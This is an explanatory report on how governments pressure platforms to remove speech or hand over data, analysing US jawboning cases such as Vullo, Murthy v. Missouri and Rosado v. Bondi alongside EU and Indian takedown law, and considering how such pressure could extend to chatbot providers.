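# How governments and information platforms coordinate over speech and data, and how this could concentrate control of AI

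## How do governments and platforms coordinate, and why does it matter for AI?

Governments influence what online companies publish, and they obtain much of what those companies know about their users. *Rosado v. Bondi*, a case summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, describes a recent American case in which federal officials demanded that Apple remove Eyes Up, an app that archives videos of immigration enforcement, and that Facebook disable a Chicago group that reported sightings of immigration agents. The officials hinted at prosecution, and both companies did so. A judge ruled in April 2026 that the officials had likely violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and the government agreed to a permanent injunction in November, according to *VICTORY*, an announcement by FIRE, the plaintiffs' lawyers.

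In this report, a platform is a company that carries other people's speech or answers their questions, such as a social network, an app store, a search engine or a chatbot provider. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Jawboning is informal pressure by officials, without a legal order, on a private company to act on speech. Collateral censorship happens when a company removes lawful speech because it fears punishment for what others say. *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (Balkin, 2018) credits the law professor Michael Meyerson with coining the phrase in 1995. Joint capture occurs when a government and a few AI companies depend on each other so much that neither checks the other and outsiders can't check either of them.

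### Forms and objects of influence

Officials have five broad means of influence. In rising order of force, with an example of each:

- Request: an official points to a post and asks the platform whether it breaks the platform's own rules.
- Reward: the US Congress ties subsidies for libraries' internet access to the use of filters.
- Threat: officials let Apple and Facebook understand that carrying reports about immigration agents could bring prosecution.
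- Legal order: Germany's 2017 Network Enforcement Act gave social networks as little as 24 hours after a complaint to take down hate speech.
- Ownership: a state that owns the national telephone company blocks websites on its own network.

In practice, the forms overlap. Apple says that it removed ICEBlock, another app for tracking immigration agents, and similar apps out of concern for agents' safety after a fatal shooting at an immigration office in Dallas. Sellers (2026) reports in *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety* that some of those concerns came from the Trump administration. On that account, officials made a request and Apple agreed with it, but the judge in the Eyes Up case saw a threat. Both descriptions can be partly right, since a company may share an official's worry and also fear the official.

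Less forceful methods of censorship can be at least as dangerous to speech as more forceful ones. Bambauer (2012), in *Orwell’s Armchair*, divides American online censorship into slightly different categories (direct control, deputizing intermediaries, payment, pretext and persuasion) and argues that the indirect methods are less legitimate than an open censorship statute. People can read a statute, challenge it in court and vote out the legislators who passed it, whereas a phone call from an official may leave no trace. Pretext, the use of an unrelated law to block material, has a similar defect. For example, the Treasury once blacklisted websites on Cuban history and culture because it suspected their owner of helping people travel to Cuba. Bambauer found that existing law significantly limited only the deputizing of intermediaries, so the government was least constrained where its methods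 were hardest to justify. Some scholars are less critical of informal methods, including Tim Wu, whom Bambauer cites and who has defended agencies that use threats in place of formal rules.

Officials can direct any of these means at speech, user data or an AI model. Speech is the familiar target, as in the Eyes Up case. User data matters because, as Noema's *The Sensitive Politics Of Information For Digital States* explains, companies may hold information that a state needs, and the state then has to buy it or take it. Legislatures have also created regular channels for obtaining such information. Elkin-Koren and Haber's *Governance by Proxy* (2016) describes legal frameworks that let agencies obtain information from intermediaries, the companies that carry or store other people's communications. Control of speech and access to data tend to go together because, as Balkin observes, many ways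 of regulating speech online require some knowledge of what users are doing.

Coordination over AI models is newer, and it differs from coordination over posts in two ways. First, when Facebook removes a post, all the other posts on the subject stay up, but when a chatbot provider changes a model's training or its system prompt (the standing instructions the provider gives the model before the user's message), the answers can change for everyone who asks. Second, officials who press Facebook to delete a post have no use for it, but those who press a frontier AI company may also want its product for their own analysts and soldiers, and the company may want the contract. Joint capture would grow out of that kind of mutual need.

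### Why companies comply

Suppose that hosting a post earns a platform one cent in advertising, and that the post carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 million penalty. The expected cost of hosting it is

0.000001 × $1,000,000 = $1,

which is a hundred times what the post earns. The platform comes out 99 cents ahead by removing it. The post may be entirely lawful. Lawfulness enters the sum only by lowering the chance of a penalty, and that chance would have to fall below one in a hundred million before the post was worth keeping. Careful review does not rescue the post either, because a minute of a lawyer's time costs far more than a cent.

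If the post is worth $50 to its author, she will publish it despite the same $1 risk. Felix Wu (2011; not Tim Wu, who is also a law professor), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, traces collateral censorship to this difference between the author's incentives and the platform's. Authors write to build a reputation, warn other people, or get even with a bad seller. The platform gets none of those rewards, and it loses almost no advertising income when it removes a single post. Authors also tend to know the facts behind what they write, while a platform has to judge strangers' claims quickly and in bulk. So the platform removes the riskiest material first, which can include true whistleblowing, because an accurate report of corporate wrongdoing looks much like libel to a message board's operator.

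Daphne Keller reviewed some twenty years of experience with laws that create legal risk for platforms, in the United States and elsewhere, and concludes that platforms facing such risk routinely err on the side of removal. For example, when John McCain's presidential campaign posted videos containing snippets of television programs, YouTube took them down after receiving copyright notices, without examining whether the complaints were valid. Wendy Seltzer, who recounts the episode, considered the videos about as clear a case of lawful use as one could find.

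Section 230, a U.S. federal statute of 1996, makes this calculation matter much less for ordinary lawsuits because it shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that weakening it would push platforms to remove more lawful speech. But Wu notes that the statute does not extend to federal criminal law or intellectual property. Copyright holders could therefore frighten YouTube, and Section 230 would not protect Apple if an official hinted at federal prosecution. An official who dislikes a post could also retaliate in an unrelated matter. If hosting the post adds a one-in-a-million chance that regulators will block a merger worth $1 billion to the company, the expected cost is $1,000, compared with one cent of income from the post.

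Chatbot providers probably have weaker legal protection than social networks, because Section 230 shields a company from liability for information that someone else provided, and a chatbot composes its own answers. A provider that cannot count on immunity has more reason to train its model to avoid content that might prompt a lawsuit or anger an official.

Customers can discourage removals. If users who hear of a removal quit the service and take more than a dollar of business with them, the platform does better to keep the post. Some advocates of liability rely on this pressure to prevent excessive blocking. Wu grants that it may help but doubts that it is enough, because users often lack a real alternative and do not know what the platform has taken down. Users cannot punish a company for a removal they never hear about, so both the official and the company have a motive to keep a request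 quiet.

### Where the ideas come from

*The Invisible Handshake* (Birnhack and Elkin-Koren, 2003) described this kind of cooperation before Facebook existed. It argued that regulators in the United States and elsewhere had allowed private points of control to develop on the internet in the 1990s, and that the state later used them to fight terrorism online. The title plays on Adam Smith's invisible hand, the market forces that had built these points of control. The handshake is the equally invisible cooperation between the state and the private sector that let the state use them.

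Governments and online businesses both gained from coordinating. In a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Invisible Handshake*, Birnhack and Elkin-Koren describe police agencies that want more capacity to monitor, and online businesses that want closer ties with the authorities and help against fraud and piracy. They warn of an "unholy alliance" between governments and large online players, an early version of the worry about joint capture. The practice is older than the internet. In *Censorship by Proxy*, Kreimer (2006) identifies the McCarthy era as the last time the American government made a focused effort to enlist private firms in controlling expression, and he looks for a remedy in the court doctrines of that time.

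Balkin (2014), in *Old School/New School Speech Regulation*, describes a shift in how governments regulate speech. Old-school regulation uses criminal penalties, damages and injunctions against speakers and publishers. New-school regulation targets the digital networks that speakers depend on, and auxiliary services such as search engines, payment systems and advertisers. Because the government often does not own this infrastructure, it has to secure the owners' cooperation with threats and incentives, including legal immunity. Owners often have reasons to help even without threats, since they want legal certainty and an uncomplicated business environment. Balkin adds that gag orders, which forbid a company to disclose a government demand, had become a routine part of digital surveillance in the United States.

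New-school methods also reverse the usual order. Under old-school regulation, a person speaks, and the state then has to prove in court that the speech was unlawful. When a platform blocks a post to avoid trouble, the speech stops before any judge has ruled on it, and the speaker has to get a company employee or an algorithm to restore it. In the 2018 essay, Balkin compares this to the licensing of printing presses in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

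That essay also describes a feedback loop between companies and governments. Companies build tools for watching and sorting what users do, largely for commercial reasons, because advertisers want to know their audience and users want to feel safe. Governments notice the tools and press for their use. The companies then build better ones, and can no longer claim that what the government wants is technically impossible. Balkin was writing about social networks, but frontier AI will probably strengthen this loop, because a company whose model can read and summarize any message, or discuss any subject on terms the company sets, can hardly claim that it lacks the means to comply.

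### Legitimate reasons to coordinate

Much of the coordination between governments and platforms is no cause for suspicion. Platforms can detect images of child sexual abuse at upload and police can find the people who made them, but neither can do both. In a fraud case, a bank may see the payment, a social network the fake advertisement and the police the complaint, and none of them recognizes the scheme until they share what they know. A government agency that discovers a security flaw in widely used software should tell the manufacturer privately, and both should keep the flaw secret only until a fix is released, because publishing it earlier would help attackers.

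Governments can act carelessly even when their aim is good. Bambauer describes how, in February 2011, the US Departments of Justice and Homeland Security seized ten domain names that they believed hosted child abuse images. One was mooo.com, which a free service called FreeDNS used to provide addresses for about 84,000 other websites. Visitors to any of these sites, including a computer administrator's blog about his hobbies and family, saw a government notice about child pornography instead. The law let the government seize the domain without telling FreeDNS, after a hearing at which only the government's side appeared. Officials returned the domain three days later, after intense protest.

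### Refusing, seeing and reversing

Neither the form of influence nor the purpose determines whether coordination is acceptable, so it helps to ask in each case who can refuse, who can see what was done, and who can reverse the decision. These questions overlap with Bambauer's proposed standards for judging censorship: openness, transparency, narrowness and accountability. In the mooo.com case, nobody outside the government could refuse, but everyone could see what had happened, and publicity led to a reversal within days.

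In the Eyes Up case, by contrast, Apple was free to refuse, at least on paper. The legal test for coercion depends on whether it could do so without fear of punishment. The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026) reports that the app stayed available on Google's store and on its own website. Its creator, Mark Hodges, could learn little from Apple about the role of officials. Apple told him that the app broke a guideline against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content", and then denied his appeal.

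Getting the removed tools restored has proved hardest. In its *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois bars officials from any action, "formal or informal", to pressure Facebook into suppressing the Chicago group. The order does not bind the companies. Goldman (2026), in *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives*, points out that the judge cannot make Facebook or Apple restore anything, because what they carry is their own editorial choice. He argues that the government had in effect already won by keeping both tools out of use for months. The settlement requires the government to notify Apple and Meta, Facebook's parent company, of the ruling, but the companies still decide whether to restore the tools.

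With an AI model, the main difficulty is noticing that something has changed. Hodges at least knew that the app was gone, but someone whose chatbot gives a blander answer than it would have given last month isn't told that anything was removed, so they have no decision to appeal.

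## When does official pressure on a platform break the law?

American officials may try to persuade a platform to take down lawful speech, but they may not coerce it. Official conduct counts as coercion if a company can reasonably understand it as a threat of punishment for hosting speech. The First Amendment binds only the government, so Facebook can delete a post for its own reasons. But if an official forced the deletion, the author may have a claim against that official. The rule protects speakers fairly well on paper, but the best-known recent case did not settle whether officials had broken it, mainly because the plaintiffs could not link the removals they complained of to particular officials.

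### Persuasion and coercion

The rule dates from *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission charged with protecting "youthful morals" sent a book distributor named Silverstein lists of publications it considered objectionable. In its notices, the commission mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions to the state's attorney general, said the local police had copies of the lists, and suggested that Silverstein's cooperation would make a referral unnecessary. A police officer then visited to see what he had done about the lists, and Silverstein pulled the titles.

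When the publishers sued, the commission replied that it had only advised booksellers of their legal rights. It could not in fact punish anyone itself. The Court acknowledged that Silverstein had been "free" to ignore the notices, since refusing would have broken no law, in a passage reproduced in Oxford University Press's *American Constitutionalism*. But it held that his compliance had not been voluntary, because people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

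The Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) concerned an official who could punish the companies she was accused of pressuring. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises every insurer doing business in the state. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members insurance underwritten by Lloyd's of London and others. Some of it was illegal, partly because it covered intentional crimes. According to the NRA, Vullo met Lloyd's executives in February 2018, about two weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. She brought up technical violations across the market, including many unrelated to the NRA, and said her department would be less interested in pursuing the unrelated ones if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, which Lloyd's agreed to do. In April she wrote to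 insurers and banks on official letterhead, encouraging them to review their ties to the NRA.

A federal appeals court found nothing unlawful in Vullo's conduct. It considered the letters even-toned and the meeting ordinary bargaining by a regulator over real violations. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed because the appeals court had considered the events separately, while anyone at Lloyd's would have read the April letters with the February meeting in mind. The NRA had to allege conduct that a person could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress its speech, and the justices held that it had done so. Vullo had offered leniency, but offering to overlook violations in exchange for compliance can coerce just as threatening to prosecute can. She could pursue the insurers' actual violations, but not as a means of punishing the NRA's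 advocacy.

The case reached the justices before any trial, so they assumed the NRA's account was true and did not decide whether Vullo had done what it alleged. They also left the appeals court free to reconsider whether she had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless the law they broke was already clear.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but warned that showing coercion is not enough, because governments coerce people whenever they enforce a law. A plaintiff also has to show how the coercion injured speech. This is easy when an official coerces a bookseller but harder when she coerces an insurer, since an insurance policy is not speech. Jackson thought the NRA might do better to claim retaliation, as the AI company Anthropic has also done against the US government. Under the test Jackson thought might apply, the speaker has to show that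 hostility to the speech was a substantial motive for the official's action, and the official can respond that she would have done the same anyway.

### One message in two wordings

Courts acknowledge that they cannot always tell where persuasion ends and coercion begins, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. Several appeals courts weigh four factors: the tone of the message, whether it mentioned consequences, whether the recipient took it as a threat, and the official's regulatory power.

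Suppose someone posts that the tap water in a small city is unsafe. The state's attorney general, who can sue companies for misleading consumers, writes to the platform. She could word her message mildly: "The attached test results from the city show that the water is safe. You may want to check this post against your rules." Or she could word it as a threat: "Remove this post by Friday. My office is reviewing how your company treats consumers, and we will take your response into account."

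| Factor | Mild wording | Threatening wording |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Offers evidence and leaves the decision to the platform | Gives an order and a deadline |
| Regulatory power | She can sue the platform | She can sue the platform |
| Taken as a threat? | A moderator checks the post and may leave it up | The company's lawyers step in and the post is gone within the hour |
| Mention of consequences | None | Ties the post to a review of the company |

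A court would very probably call the mild message persuasion and the threatening one coercion. No single factor is decisive, and small changes in the facts can change the result. If a school board in another state had sent the threatening wording, the platform could have ignored it. The Supreme Court made a similar comparison between a stern letter from a school board and one from a federal prosecutor. If the attorney general had instead offered to drop her review once the post was gone, she would sound friendlier but would be doing what Vullo allegedly did with Lloyd's. Even the mild wording doesn't guarantee that her message is lawful. If her deputy had phoned the day before to mention the review, a judge would have to consider the call and the message together.

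The recipient's reaction is hard to rely on, because a company that gave in to pressure may prefer to describe the decision as its own. Justice Neil Gorsuch cautioned that all the factors are only guideposts. In his view, the appeals court missed an obvious threat because it went through them one by one.

### The missing link in *Murthy v. Missouri*

In 2021, White House officials pressed Facebook to suppress posts that discouraged people from taking Covid vaccines. When one post stayed up, an official complained that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". Another told the company that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it". The administration's spokespeople publicly raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what users post. Other contacts were much milder. Facebook approached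 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in early 2020 for reliable information, and platforms often asked the agency to check claims. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) forwarded reports of false election claims, usually with a note that it would take no action whatever the platform decided.

Missouri and Louisiana sued in May 2022. Five individuals joined them that August: three doctors who had questioned lockdowns or vaccine mandates, the owner of a news website, and a health activist named Jill Hines. On July 4, 2023, Terry Doughty, a federal district judge in Louisiana, granted a preliminary injunction against the White House, the Surgeon General's office, the CDC, CISA, the FBI and two other agencies. The injunction barred them from urging or encouraging platforms "in any manner" to remove protected speech. Most false statements are protected speech,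 so a CDC scientist could not have encouraged Facebook, even politely, to delete a post that gave the wrong vaccine dosage.

The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit narrowed the order a few months later. It removed the two other agencies, the State Department and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, from the order and limited the ban to coercion and "significant encouragement", by which it meant active, meaningful control over a company's decision. It thought the White House, together with the Surgeon General's office, had probably coerced platforms, as had the FBI. In its view, the CDC and CISA had significantly encouraged platforms without coercing them. The injunction still covered every platform and user, whatever the subject.

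In *Murthy v. Missouri* (June 2024), the Supreme Court reversed the injunction by six votes to three. It did not rule on whether any official broke the law, because the majority held that nobody in the case had standing to seek the injunction. Standing requires a plaintiff to show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that, for each official or agency, the plaintiffs needed evidence that it had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic and that the platform had then restricted a plaintiff's speech on that topic. They also had to show that the platform was responding to the pressure and not just applying its own rules. The lower courts had reasoned more loosely that, because the government pressed the platforms and the platforms removed content, the pressure probably led to the removals.

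Most of the plaintiffs could not link the restrictions they complained of to earlier government communications with the same platform. Platforms had first restricted each of the three doctors in 2020, before the White House and the CDC began talking to the companies involved. The doctors' later restrictions came from Twitter and LinkedIn, but they relied on a report in which Facebook told the White House it had demoted a post favoring natural immunity. The record contained no evidence that the White House had ever communicated with LinkedIn. Jim Hoft, the website owner, blamed FBI warnings about hacked material for a removal on Twitter, but Twitter had acted under a rule against sharing intimate images without consent, and the account belonged to his brother. Louisiana complained that Facebook had demoted a state legislator's post about vaccinating children, but never gave the date, so it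 was unclear whether Facebook had acted before or after consulting the CDC.

Hines came closest to linking Facebook's restrictions to government pressure. In July 2021, Facebook deleted one of her groups, three months after a White House official had suggested that it stop recommending groups with a history of vaccine misinformation. But Facebook had replied that it already recommended no health groups, and the official had not asked it to delete any. A better link was Facebook's restriction of her account in May 2022 over an article about heart inflammation in vaccinated teenagers, about a year after the CDC had warned the company about unproven claims of side effects. The majority accepted that she had "one or two potentially viable links". However, Facebook had begun reducing the reach of her pages in October 2020, before Joe Biden was elected.

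Even proof that officials had caused past removals would not have been enough for Hines, because she wanted an injunction and so had to show that officials were likely to cause more. By the time she sued, the White House was sending the platforms few messages about Covid, and the CDC had stopped meeting with them. Facebook kept restricting her posts in the spring of 2023, while the government was winding down its pandemic response, and the majority took this as a sign that an order against officials would not have helped her. Barrett observed that in a suit for damages, the cause of past removals would be "the whole ball game". But an official sued for damages can plead qualified immunity, so a speaker who sues after the pressure has stopped may be too late for an injunction and also unable to collect damages.

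Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with two colleagues, thought that Hines had presented ample evidence. In his account, Facebook could hardly refuse the White House, since it depended on Section 230, feared an antitrust suit, and needed American diplomats to defend its interests in Europe. He cited a Facebook executive's explanation of why the company had removed posts suggesting that the coronavirus had leaked from a laboratory, which was that "we were under pressure from the administration and others to do more". Plaintiffs will rarely find more direct evidence. But the executive was explaining a policy, and none of the restrictions that the majority examined involved a laboratory-leak post. The opinions also seem to disagree about the order of events. Alito placed the policy change in February 2021, after tense conversations with the new administration, while the majority wrote that Facebook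 had expanded its Covid rules early that month, before White House officials made contact.

The majority reasonably wanted dates and names before a court began supervising dozens of officials. But its test works much better against an official who complains about a post than against one who gets a policy changed. A changed policy can lead to thousands of removals, none of them linked to a named official. Barrett accepted that Facebook might keep removing Hines's posts under a rule it had adopted at the White House's request. She reasoned that, because the White House had stopped pressing Facebook, an injunction against the White House would be unlikely to change anything.

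### The consent decree of March 2026

The justices had reversed the injunction but had not thrown out the lawsuit. In November 2024, Doughty let the plaintiffs look for more evidence of standing. On his first day back as president, Donald Trump signed an executive order accusing the previous administration of having "trampled free speech rights". The government no longer wanted to defend what that administration had done. On March 23, 2026, the government and the plaintiffs signed a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce.

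The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from threatening Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube with legal, regulatory or economic punishment to get protected speech removed or demoted. It also bars them from unilaterally directing or vetoing a platform's moderation decisions. The restrictions last ten years and cover only posts by the plaintiffs: Hines, Hoft, one of the doctors (Aaron Kheriaty), and officials and agencies of Missouri and Louisiana acting in their official roles. They do not apply to the White House or the FBI, although the Fifth Circuit had thought both probably coerced platforms. The three agencies can still give platforms information and say publicly that a post is wrong.

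A plaintiff who suspects a violation must first notify the agency and give it at least fifteen business days to investigate. If the agency does not correct the problem, a judge can order it to withdraw the statement and can declare the statement void, but can do little else. This remedy is weak against a threat made by telephone, because a platform that was going to give in would have done so weeks earlier.

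Missouri's officials describe the decree in much grander terms. In *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory*, Attorney General Catherine Hanaway announced the end of "the biggest violation of the First Amendment in our nation's history". According to her office, the decree acknowledges that the Biden administration censored posts about Covid, the 2020 election and Hunter Biden's laptop. Her office also relied on Doughty's 2023 findings, including his statement that virtually all of the suppressed speech was conservative. The Supreme Court had written that many of his findings appeared to be clearly erroneous. For instance, he had cited a "streamlined process for censorship requests" at Twitter. The record showed only that Twitter had pointed a White House official to a reporting portal after the official asked it to remove an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter.

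Critics regard the decree as a deal between parties who agreed with each other. DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish*, argues that by 2026 the government "wanted to lose". She points out that the passage Missouri quotes as an acknowledgment is a summary of the plaintiffs' allegations, and that two of its three subjects predate Biden's presidency. The signatures support her point about the parties, since two of the three doctors did not sign as plaintiffs because they had joined the administration they were suing. One of them, Jay Bhattacharya, now runs the National Institutes of Health.

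DiResta's account of what the decree establishes is stronger than Missouri's. The parties agreed that the decree was not an admission about any fact or law, except where its text explicitly provides otherwise, and no judge weighed evidence before approving it. Missouri's best support is an introductory sentence about preventing "such censorship" from recurring, which follows a quotation from Trump's order. But DiResta slightly overstates her case in writing that the decree leaves the agencies free to do what they had done. That claim fits the CDC and CISA, since even the Fifth Circuit did not accuse them of coercion. It is less certain for the Surgeon General's office, because the Supreme Court never decided whether anyone had made threats.

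Only the parties can enforce the decree, so it does little directly for people outside the case. According to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, the Washington Post's editorial board praised it as an example that future litigants could cite against the government. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, whose critique DiResta cites, considers it too narrow and not aimed at the current risk of jawboning.

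### *Rosado v. Bondi* and the ICEBlock suit

Kassandra Rosado, who ran the Chicago Facebook group about immigration agents, and Kreisau Group, the company behind the Eyes Up app, had the evidence that Hines lacked. They could name the officials (Attorney General Pam Bondi and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem), the companies and the items removed, and they could show that officials had demanded the removals before they happened. The record in *Murthy* ran to more than 26,000 pages but lacked this link between officials' demands and removals. In the Chicago case, the officials had supplied much of the evidence themselves through public statements. Judge Jorge Alonso cited several statements by Noem and Bondi in his April ruling and called them "intimations of a threat", according to a Chicago Tribune report in the Miami Herald.

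Bondi's announcement about ICEBlock shows how much one public statement can prove. On October 2, 2025, she said, "We reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app", and added that Apple had done so. Her statement establishes the order of events and gives an official's own account of why the app disappeared. When the official has also hinted at prosecution, a plaintiff can use the same public record to prove both that the official caused the removal and that there was a threat.

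An official's boast is not much use as evidence unless it is specific. The *Murthy* plaintiffs also started from public statements in which officials boasted of working with platforms, but those statements did not connect any official to the removal of a particular plaintiff's post. Officials may exaggerate their influence, too. Apple has given its own reasons for removing ICEBlock, and Bondi had an obvious political reason to claim the credit.

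It also helped Rosado that her group was still off Facebook and the Eyes Up app was still off Apple's store when she sued, because the injury she alleged was continuing. Alonso could address it by forbidding officials to press the companies to "continue to suppress" either one. He could not order the companies themselves to act, because neither was a defendant. As Barrett had noted in *Murthy*, an order against officials does not bind a platform that is not a party to the case. The two sides could not agree on the injunction's wording, so Alonso followed the language of *Backpage.com v. Dart* (2015), in which the regional appeals court had stopped a sheriff from scaring credit-card companies away from a website with adult advertisements. He also made the government email the order to Meta and Apple, including the individual employees whom officials had contacted, so they would at least know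 that a court had forbidden the threats.

The docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists no appeal of the injunction up to late October 2026. The government asked Alonso to dismiss the case in June, lost in August, and agreed to the permanent injunction in November. No appeals court therefore appears to have reviewed his reasoning, and judges elsewhere need not follow it. His ruling is still stronger evidence of what officials did than the *Murthy* decree, because the government was contesting the case when he made it.

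Joshua Aaron, the creator of ICEBlock, sued Bondi, Noem and other officials in Washington, D.C., in December 2025 and is still waiting for a ruling. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined his legal team in March 2026, and its *Amended Complaint* (2026) opens with Bondi's announcement. The government's lawyers argue in *Defendants' Reply in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that Aaron has no standing to claim that Bondi coerced Apple. According to the summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*, they say he has merely assumed that official criticism led Apple to act, without separating it from Apple's own reasons. The same argument won *Murthy*, but it fits poorly with Bondi's announcement, in which she presented the removal as Apple's response to her demand.

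Aaron also makes a claim that does not depend on Apple. He alleges that four officials publicly warned him he was under investigation, and that he responded by giving up plans for an Android version, changing his travel and moving to encrypted messages. The government calls his fear subjective and speculative, and denies that anyone made a threat. Both sides finished their main written arguments on April 24, and the judge, Dabney Friedrich, had not ruled by mid-November.

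### Why the right is hard to enforce

Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026) that the law on paper is now stronger than most courts have realized. Before *Vullo*, some judges asked whether an official had meant to suppress speech, and others asked whether the pressure had been strong enough to "overwhelm" the company. Lakier reads *Vullo* as settling the dispute with a categorical rule that officials may never use threats or promises to get around the First Amendment's limits on their formal powers. Under that rule, it doesn't matter how small the threat was or whether it worked. She concedes that judges may miss this, since the opinion dealt mostly with the NRA's facts and did not expressly reject the older cases. The justices also called the four-factor test a useful guide, so a judge who preferred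 to ask how strong the pressure was could probably still do so.

A better rule does not by itself bring more cases to court. Lakier thinks nobody can say with confidence how common informal pressure is, because it is easy to hide, but she believes officials have used it more and more aggressively. Companies often find it cheaper to comply than to resist, even when the pressure is mild, and a company that complies is unlikely to sue. The person who wrote the affected post would often be willing to sue, but may never learn that an official was involved. Lakier concludes that courts cannot manage the problem alone and that legislatures and the executive branch have to help. The JAWBONE Act, a bill in Congress, is one attempt to do so.

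Officials can also learn from these cases how to hide coercion. Bondi and Noem made the claims in *Rosado* easier to prove by talking publicly about what they had done. A more careful official would phone the platform, mention no consequences, ask for a change of policy instead of the removal of one post, and tell nobody. Alito warned in his *Murthy* dissent that a coercive campaign "carried out with enough sophistication" may get by.

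Chatbot users would find it especially hard to establish standing to sue. If officials pressed a provider to make its model avoid a subject, no user could point to a deleted post or the date of its removal. Users would have to sue as listeners. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* similarly argued that they had a right to hear the people whom platforms had silenced. The Supreme Court called that theory "startlingly broad" and required a concrete, specific connection between the listener and a speaker. A person who asks a chatbot about vaccines would struggle to show one. The provider would have a much stronger claim, but it has the same reasons as Apple or Lloyd's to comply quietly.

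Some scholars worry more that a broad rule would silence useful government speech. Daphne Keller, whom Lakier quotes, argues that officials should be able to yell at platforms. Voters elect politicians to advance their stated policies, and Keller thinks it would be perverse if politicians lost the right to speak up for those policies once they won office. Lakier partly agrees, since large for-profit companies control much of what people read and official criticism can make them more responsive to the public.

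Vullo made a similar objection in her own defense, and the justices answered that officials may condemn views they dislike as forcefully as they wish, so long as they do not use their power to punish them. That answer is sound for a senator giving a speech but less reassuring for a regulator, because her power is one of the things that can turn her criticism into a threat. The officials with the most power over platforms are also often the ones who know most about fraud or public health. They can reduce the risk by writing instead of telephoning, publishing what they send, and making clear that nothing will happen if the platform disagrees. CISA usually made that last point clear, and the Fifth Circuit still held that it had probably broken the law by significantly encouraging removals. The Supreme Court expressed no view on that test, so it remains unsettled whether officials can break the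 law by encouraging a removal without threatening anyone.

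## What can governments legally order platforms to remove, hand over or sell?

A formal demand, unlike a phone call from an official, leaves a record, but often no judge sees it before it reaches the company. American investigators generally need a judge's warrant to read someone's private messages. But they can learn the person's name with a subpoena that an agency signs itself, and they can buy a record of the person's movements without any legal process. Indian officials can notify a platform that a post is unlawful and give it three hours to act. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent to sell the American business or lose it.

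### Removal orders in the European Union

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on platforms, has applied in full since February 2024. It leaves other EU laws and the laws of each member country to define illegal speech and determine which officials may order a removal. An order may therefore come from a court in one country and from a regulator or the police in another, and it needs a judge's approval only where national law requires it.

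The Act adds a common procedure. An authority that orders a post removed must cite a law, explain why the post breaks it, identify where the post is, and tell the platform how to appeal. The platform must report what it did and tell the author about the order, including the reasons for it and the ways to challenge it. It must tell the author by the time it takes the post down, unless the authority has set another time. The platform and the author can both contest the order in the courts of the country that issued it. Orders to hand over information about a particular user follow a similar procedure and cover only what the platform already holds.

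A separate EU law of 2021 is much stricter about terrorist material. A national authority, which need not be a court, can order a platform to remove it within one hour and can forbid the platform from telling the author for six weeks, renewable once for the same period. The platform and the author can challenge the order in court, but in practice only after the post has been removed.

Trusted flaggers have less formal power. These are charities, trade associations, police units or other organizations that a national regulator has certified as expert at spotting illegal content. Platforms must deal with their notices before other notices but do not have to agree with them, and no judge reviews the notices beforehand. If a platform removes a post, it must give the author a statement of reasons, and the author can appeal within the company and then to an independent dispute body or a court.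 The regulator can suspend a flagger that sends many poor notices.

A flagger's notice still carries some legal weight, because a platform that knows about illegal content and leaves it up can lose its immunity from liability. A single post earns a platform so little that it has little reason to contest the notice. The pressure to remove the post is probably greatest when the flagger is a police unit, which may also be able to open an investigation.

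### India's takedown system

Section 69A of India's Information Technology Act lets the central government block content on listed grounds such as national security and public order. It is one of two legal routes described in Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026). A committee of officials examines each request, and the rules call for a hearing, but no judge approves the order and the process is confidential. A company that refuses to comply commits a crime. In one case, officials blocked a satirical website without giving its owner a hearing notice or a copy of the order (Verfassungsblog, 2026). The Delhi High Court later made them provide the order and hear him.

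Section 79 works through liability instead. It protects Indian platforms from liability for what users post, much as Section 230 does in the United States. But under section 79(3)(b), a platform loses that protection if it leaves a post up after the government has notified it that the post is unlawful. No judge approves these notices either. The government sends many of them through Sahyog, a portal that the Home Ministry's cybercrime center set up. Under amended rules in force since November 15, 2025, only senior officials can send the notices, and they must give reasons. The changes were meant to make removals more transparent and accountable, according to Digital India's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021*.

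On February 20, 2026, the deadline for platforms in India to act on a notice fell from 36 hours to three (SCC Online, 2026). Outlook India's *Centre Cuts Sensitive Content Takedown Window To 2 Hours* (2026) gives the limit for sensitive content as two hours. The government confirmed in August that it had enacted shorter deadlines, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). Three hours leaves little time to translate a post in a regional language and have a lawyer review it.

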